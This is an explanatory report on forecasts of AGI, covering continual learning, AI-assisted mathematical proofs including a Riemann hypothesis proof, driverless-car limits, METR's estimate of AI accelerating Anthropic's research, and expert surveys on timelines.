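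Memory within a task matters, since Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning. For tasks of that length, saved text seems a good substitute for learning. A job that lasts for years is harder, because the notes keep growing and the model has to find the relevant one when it is needed. Some skills are also difficult to write down.

Developers could instead leave the weights fixed and replace the model often. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that continual learning makes little sense for a leading model when its developer trains a new one every couple of months. Retraining works well for public knowledge, such as a new programming language, but badly for what an agent learns inside one company, which the developer may never see. The company could train its own copy, but the same reader thought the company would have to repeat the training whenever a better model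 came out.

The readers also debated an argument by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that developers can't turn a system trained to imitate people into one that learns continually. One reader replied that models keep learning during reinforcement learning and stop only because developers freeze the weights. If so, the obstacle may be cost and convenience. However, reinforcement learning typically uses huge numbers of attempts with clear scores, while an employee gets a few vague corrections, so leaving the process running would not make a model learn as fast as an employee.

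Researchers have known since the 1980s that training a neural network on something new can erase what it learned before, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material into the new training data, but each update then requires more computation.

Another reader on Astral Codex Ten imagined an AI that learned continually, but 100 times more slowly than a person. A colleague who would normally demonstrate a task five to ten times would have to demonstrate it 500 to 1,000 times, which no office would tolerate. But copies of a model can pool their experience. If 1,000 copies did the same job and their experience added up, together they would learn ten times as fast as one person. Pooling would help a lot with learning to do tax returns, which are similar everywhere, but very little with learning a particular client's habits.

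### Whether AI has to learn as people do

An AI system that needs a lot of practice to learn can still become very good if practice is easy to get. AlphaStar completed its 60,000 years of play within weeks because many copies played at once. A system's final skill matters more than how much practice it took when forecasting what AI will do.

Bouchard replies that most experience is hard to collect. Because of privacy, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, and there are few of closed-door business negotiations. A factory worker may use a machine that nobody has ever filmed. Even where data is plentiful, circumstances change, and a professional player surprised by a strange new strategy will usually adapt within a few games. Bouchard thinks nearly all occupations involve this kind of change, and research most of all.

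This argument is good for therapy but weaker for software, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works. It also depends on models needing fresh training data for every new situation, which the ARC-AGI-3 results make doubtful.

Bouchard thinks scaling would not be enough to close the gap, partly because of the electricity it would need. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest improvement. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that scaling alone will be enough, but developers can also make training more efficient. Time horizons grew more than tenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra without any such expansion of the power supply.

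Bouchard also argues that AI cannot learn from video in the way that language models learn from text, and that more computing power won't help. Assran and colleagues at Meta had already made some progress on this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. The model could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up objects and putting them where the researchers wanted. Sixty-two hours is a realistic amount of practice for a person, but moving objects around a table is much simpler than housework.

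AGI could therefore still be near even if scaling alone won't produce it. Developers are already changing their methods as well as scaling them. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten expect the companies to put far more effort into new methods if scaling stops improving their models.

### New proofs from a single prompt

Bouchard's last reason was the easiest to test. Bouchard wrote that people had prompted language models billions of times, yet there was still not one example of a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Elsewhere in 2025, Bouchard told a critic that it would count as a novel idea if someone asked a model to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs, and the model did it.

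In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that OpenAI had not run a control. The mathematician Xiao Ma got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, by telling it that a disproof existed, asking for some profound ideas and having it pursue one. The new model might therefore have been only slightly better than the old one. This is a fair objection to treating the disproof as a leap in ability. But Ma's result also makes Bouchard's position harder to defend, because it suggests that models already in use could produce new mathematics.

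OpenAI's next release was much larger. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to solve each one even if it was "open". Each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown:

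| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems with results | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | Another 27% |
| Complete computer-checkable proof | 42% |
| Results that were counterexamples | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

The low share of counterexamples matters because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, while a general proof has to cover infinitely many.

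One of the results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians knew that all the zeros still in question have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, which is about 10<sup>14</sup> for *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference for that *x* is at most about 10<sup>8</sup>.

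This proof was an exception to the single-prompt procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and people edited the paper to make it more readable. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't study the method closely.

The results clearly pass Bouchard's test as far as new proofs go, but it is less clear whether they contain new ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Some critics say that models can only recombine what they have read, but mathematicians value some combinations very highly. Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, said in March that people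 prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Specialists disagree about how much the October results matter. In *The Mathocalypse*, his account of the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) finds "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects people to build on them, though he knows of no direct practical use so far. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, who is much less impressed, calls the collection a disorganised mess in *Slopocalypse* (2026). He argues that mathematicians really want new understanding, and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. He may be right about what mathematics is for, but the model did solve problems that experts had failed to solve, which is the ability Bouchard said was missing.

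### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after months of work with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

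Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million.

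In his statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Claude could not have produced the proof alone and that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. He is right that the proof was a collaboration, so it is weaker evidence of independent research than it first appears. But the October results show that a model can solve hard problems with very little guidance, and the Riemann proof shows that a model can supply crucial steps in an argument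 too long for its human partner to follow.

Marcus also says that, as far as he has heard, the proof has not yet introduced any new techniques or concepts. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so mathematicians will have to understand the argument before they can judge whether its ideas are new.

Some critics think an argument nobody understands hardly counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof and gain insight from it. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says the purpose of mathematics is to explain why something is true, and that this proof doesn't. These are reasons to want a better proof, but they don't explain how a system that could only repeat its training data might have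 helped to find a correct one.

### Why success in mathematics may not spread

Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. As Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains, answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Alpöge and Claude also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over many years. Marcus doubts that such resources would help much in biology, business or robotics, where it is hard to prove an answer correct. He compares the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess.

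Automatic checking also changes what counts as a good success rate. OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of its problems. That is an excellent rate if a computer can identify the failures, because they waste only computing time. A lawyer who got 9% of contracts right would be useless, since someone would have to read every contract carefully to find the good ones.

The October release gives some reason to think that models can judge their own work without a formal check. Well over half the results came without a complete Lean proof, yet OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs by 10 October. Mowshowitz points out that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so there would probably have been more withdrawals if the model were bad at spotting its own errors. However, mathematical arguments can be checked by thinking hard about them, while a business plan can fail despite careful reasoning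 because of a fact that nobody had.

Writing is a less encouraging example. The Intrinsic Perspective notes that language models have produced passable prose for about five years, but readers can still often recognise it as machine-made and poor. It suggests that AI may take over fields where people can verify answers or search through possible ones, but remain mediocre in others. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, similarly argues that OpenAI disclosed too little about training for outsiders to tell whether the model behind the October results learned to reason better in general or just learned mathematics.

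Even within mathematics, people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). OpenAI's model worked without a human strategy on most of its problems, but people had posed those problems. Choosing a question worth asking is a different kind of novelty, which the October test did not measure.

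### Musk, LeCun and driverless cars

The Riemann proof revived an argument about jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities. NDTV (2026) reports that Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still can't manage level-5 driving, which means driving anywhere and in any conditions a person could handle. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

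One person answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. One billion hours is 50 million times as long as 20 hours. But someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 100,000 hours of experience by the age of 17, and a billion hours is only 10,000 times as much. That gap is still enormous, and it supports the claim that AI learns inefficiently.

Another reply was that superhuman driverless cars already carry paying customers. Waymo's record partly supports this. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, in the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

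But on 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

Both sides can therefore cite Waymo as evidence. In the places and conditions where the company operates, its cars seem to be much safer than people. They aren't level-5 cars, because they drive only in places and conditions that Waymo chooses. Crash rates also leave out part of what makes a good driver. Bouchard remarked in 2025 that a parked car is perfectly safe. Similarly, a car that drives into a construction site without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash figures.

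The freeway incidents fit the sceptics' account of novelty quite well, since most human drivers would guess what a line of patrol cars across the road meant, even if they had never seen one. The incidents also show that cars running the same software can share a weakness. Waymo therefore had to stop freeway rides everywhere, whereas a bad human driver is a problem on only one road at a time. But once engineers find a solution, they can install it in every car, which is faster than teaching each human driver separately.

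Driving is a poor guide to the order in which AI will master other work. Bouchard argued in 2025 that if AI copes too badly with novelty to take over driving, which is routine, then science and philosophy should be harder still. A year later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still could not drive everywhere. A task's difficulty for people is evidently not a reliable measure of its difficulty for AI. Musk's inference has the same weakness, since a system's exceptional ability in mathematics is little evidence of whether it can handle a roadblock.

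How much these gaps delay AGI depends partly on the definition. Clumsy robots would not lower a system's score on the ten-ability test from Hendrycks and colleagues, but they would matter under a definition based on whole professions. The cars on the freeway, however, seem to have misjudged an unusual situation rather than lacked physical skill, since they could steer and brake well. Office workers also have to deal with unusual situations.

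## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Forecasts based on METR's time horizons assume that AI will keep improving at about its recent rate. That rate may be too low if AI is doing a growing share of AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Some people use the phrase only for AI that designs its successor with no human help, but AI that assists human researchers could also speed up progress.

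Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and each generation makes the company's researchers 1.25 times as fast. The second generation then takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. Five generations take about 40 months, whereas a forecaster who assumed 12 months for each would expect 60.

Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so progress accelerates only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. If each generation needs 1.25 times as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every generation takes 12 months. If it needs 1.5 times as much, progress slows down despite AI's help.

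### Three kinds of speed-up

Someone who says that AI has made research "twice as fast" may mean that each employee works faster, that the company finds better methods faster, or that its models improve faster. These speedups can differ greatly. Faster employees still have to wait for experiments, which need scarce computing power. Better methods are also only one source of better models, because companies improve models by training them with more computing power too.

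Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how to convert one number into another. A simple version of the calculation assumes that half of the usual progress comes from better methods and half from growth in training. It also assumes that employees' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding methods, so that

research output = √(employee speed × computing power for experiments)

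If AI changes only the employees' speed, the results are as follows, with 1 as the normal rate:

| | Employees work 1.7 times as fast | Models improve 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Employee speed | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Research output | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Improvement of models | 1.15 | 1.7 |

Making employees 1.7 times as fast therefore makes models improve only 15% faster. For models to improve 1.7 times as fast, employees would have to work almost six times as fast. The exact number depends on the assumptions, but even if nobody ever had to wait for experiments, employees would still have to work 2.4 times as fast.

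This explains how Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could conclude earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

In these calculations, "employee speed" covers all of a technical employee's work, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold speed-up as being as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of this work in each hour. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate.

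Nobody has measured well how much AI is speeding up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that found AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times.

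Counting code doesn't settle the matter either. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

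### METR's estimate

METR tried to measure more directly how fast models are improving. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were judging performance on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

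The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). That is about 1.9 times as fast, and METR's 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or that the company tunes its models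 to benchmarks less than others do.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two further reasons why 1.9 may be too high. Progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, and the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, so its figure may be too low.

METR is confident that this speed-up did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's computing power for training. It guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

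In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, finds the number more plausible. She estimates that employees would at first need to be four to nine times as fast to double the rate of progress. After months of faster progress had used up the easier ideas, they might need to be ten times as fast.

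The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused roughly a doubling, and different assumptions about computing power would change the answer a lot. The staff voted with emoji and could not see how much they would have done without AI.

### What outsiders can check

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, and its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, including scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and hiring, internal surveys, and documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get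 to.

METR wrote roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes METR's reasons for ruling out training as the cause and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too.

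Outsiders can calculate the trend for released models, but that doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether progress has lastingly sped up. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at those models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. A lasting acceleration looks much more likely when the newer internal models are included, but outsiders have to take those models' scores on trust.

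Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But its earlier public statements were more cautious. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. There is no strong reason to think that Anthropic invented the speed-up, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI found only a small increase at its own company, so Anthropic's figure may not apply to the whole industry.

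### From METR's estimate to a superhuman AI researcher

Lifland and colleagues based their November forecast largely on this estimate. They calculated that AI's share of the speed-up brought progress to 1.7 times the normal rate. METR's own numbers give about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the world was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

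They then extended several trends to see when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
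| A simple model by Tom Davidson in which progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |

Research taste is skill at judging which ideas are worth testing. It matters so much to the forecast because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. In the simple calculation above, models improve twice as fast when employees work nine times as fast, but improving four times as fast would require employees to work 49 times as fast. A company whose AI chose better experiments could avoid much of this problem by learning more from the same computing power.

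The first method assumes that research taste will keep improving at its recent rate. The second assumes that the speed-up grows exponentially. In August, Lifland and colleagues used the same idea to predict when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so he predicted an automated coder in May 2028.

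Most of the dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They draw heavily on data from Anthropic, and two use what its staff said about their own speed. Davidson's model also assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute.

The project's full model produced the most dramatic result. It simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months was slower than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

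### What the model had expected

Before METR's report, even the project's most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. They found several possible mistakes but reached no firm conclusion. The size of the speed-up had already mattered a great deal in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which gave later dates than its predecessor partly because it assumed a smaller speed-up before AI fully automated coding.

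Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure doesn't repair such a mistake. Out of 10,000 simulations in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7. They got there through unusual combinations of settings, and the forecast then relies on the same model to project what happens next. In the middle case among them, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the real speed-up came from something else, those simulations matched the figure for the wrong reason, and their later dates may be wrong too. The February date therefore deserves little weight.

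The model's assumptions about research taste are also hard to test. It assumes that the benefit of taste grows exponentially as taste rises above the human average. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment, one nine standard deviations above would get about 50 times as much (3.7<sup>3</sup>). No such researcher has ever existed, so there is no data to support the 50-fold figure.

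The simple extrapolations depend less on the model, but they still hold only if METR's central estimate is roughly right. At the low end of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues considered for May, so there would be little reason to change a forecast.

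Still, the model's prediction was too low, which counts against sceptics who thought AI could not noticeably speed up research until it could do the whole job by itself.

### Computing power and new ideas

Another explanation for the speed-up, from Tadepalli, is that researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from the power used for experiments. In the simple calculation, doubling the rate of progress requires three times the research output, so employee speed multiplied by computing power for experiments has to be nine times its normal level. If computing power for experiments were three times its normal level, employees would have to be only three times as fast. Much of the acceleration would then have come from spending more on chips, and could stop when that spending stopped.

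METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all produce nothing useful.

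Anthropic's staff told METR that AI so far mostly helps people do research instead of doing it alone, though METR also saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. McCandlish summarized the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model without people. METR's separate tests in November support this, since its researchers could not use any of the new tests of AI that models designed.

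People who expect a superhuman AI researcher soon have good replies to part of this. AI can save researchers a lot of time without having original ideas, because a person can choose the experiment and leave the programming to it. Outsiders may also underestimate what AI does inside the companies, which have better models than the public does and can spend far more on running them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in computing power at about 10,000 times.

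AI could therefore be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic without being able to lead the research. These replies are less convincing as a defence of the 2027 forecast, because a superhuman AI researcher has to choose the questions and recognise a good result as well as run the experiments. Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. His projection assumes that AI will take over choosing research questions as steadily as it took over easier tasks such as programming, and past data can't establish that it will.

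Mowshowitz accepts that progress has sped up, and thinks that people who found METR's report surprising should have changed their minds months earlier. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. One of his reasons is that the measurements are noisy, and small errors in the estimated acceleration become large errors in the predicted date.

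In the example of the company with 12-month generations, the first three generations take about 32 months if each makes research 1.15 times as fast, and about 27 if each makes it 1.35 times as fast. Delays or an early release could easily hide that difference. By the tenth generation the gap is much larger, with totals of 69 months and 44.

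## Expert opinion and forecasting records as evidence

Few people can check calculations like these, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence that METR used at Anthropic. Most people with a view about AGI therefore rely partly on others who seem to know more.

### When another person's belief is evidence

Someone's belief is evidence to the extent that she would probably believe something else if the facts were different. A doctor's diagnosis is evidence because she would usually have given a different one to a patient with a different illness. A belief about AGI is more likely to follow the facts in this way if the person holding it:

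- knows the subject
- has a record of accurate forecasts
- reached the view independently of other forecasters
- has no stake in the answer

Independence matters more than one might expect. Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

forecasters whose errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.1, a thousand forecasters are worth about ten independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth two. People who forecast AGI study the same METR graph and try the same chatbots, so their errors probably have a lot in common. Sarma and colleagues find it significant that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But the people who answer surveys and bet in markets can read about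 the models, so these are not three separate confirmations.

A stake in AI can make a person's forecast more or less credible, depending on whether they gain from being right or from being believed. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a useful signal, since investors lose money if they are wrong. A chief executive who is raising money benefits when investors expect AGI soon, even if it arrives late. People can also exaggerate for better reasons. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

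Every group that people commonly defer to lacks detailed knowledge of AI, lacks a forecasting record, or has a stake in the answer. AI researchers know the methods, but few have a forecasting record, and designing a training method takes different skills from predicting how fast a whole field will move. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, mostly lack detailed knowledge of AI. Company leaders can see unreleased models but have by far the largest stake. Critics often know the field well and don't profit from the companies' success, but those known for scepticism also have something to lose by changing sides.

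### What experts answer

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. AI Impacts, a research group, has since run a larger survey four times among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and to superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)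 gives its latest dates for AGI.

| Date of survey | Who answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from the four groups | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | The same | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
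| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |

The results depend on who replies. Of the people at the AGI conferences, 65% answered Müller and Bostrom, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Its median forecast was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It thinks its sample probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew from. These staff include many of the best-informed people, who also have the largest stake.

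Researchers have been moving their forecasts earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, and it has since moved to 2042. The 2042 figure was already out of date when it was published, because respondents gave their answers before most of 2025's progress and all of 2026's.

The expert panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for a date, assuming that this happened, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the date of even odds in the late 2050s. By the same calculation,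 a typical expert gives AGI somewhat less than a 20% chance of arriving within ten years.

The question's wording also leads to later dates. A panelist might expect AGI in 2035 but think that her colleagues will argue about the label until 2045, so her correct answer to the institute's question would be 2045. The definition is demanding too, since AI has to beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

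A median also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why tasks and jobs get different dates

AI Impacts asks when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do every occupation. These milestones sound almost the same, but in the 2024 survey the median forecasts were 2042 for the first and 2098 for the second, 56 years apart. In 2023 they were 2047 and 2116.

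These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both answers are about what machines could do, whether or not employers use them. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers are not sure why the gap is so large. The word "occupation" may make people picture a particular job, such as surgeon or primary-school teacher, and think about its hardest part. "Every task" is more abstract and perhaps easier to accept.

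The wording of a survey question affects forecasts even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. Sarma and colleagues find that framing effects of this kind can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

Nobody has shown that one wording produces more accurate answers than the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* argues for combining answers about tasks with those about occupations, and for showing the whole range of responses. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 misleads readers about what this community of researchers thinks.

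### What 76% answering "unlikely" means

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers, published in March 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part. Its headline mentions only language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

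Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about AGI. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, an AAAI chapter on another topic, reports that only 36% of respondents answered its questions, which would be about 170 people.

The 76% did not rule out near-term AGI. "Unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses the word for anything up to 33%. A researcher who thinks scaling has a 10% chance of producing AGI should answer "unlikely", or even "very unlikely".

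The question also left out new methods. Suppose the same researcher gives scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI within ten years. She thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 20% chance someone will find a better method in time. Her total chance of AGI within ten years is then 10% + 90% × 20% = 28%, even though she belongs to the 76%.

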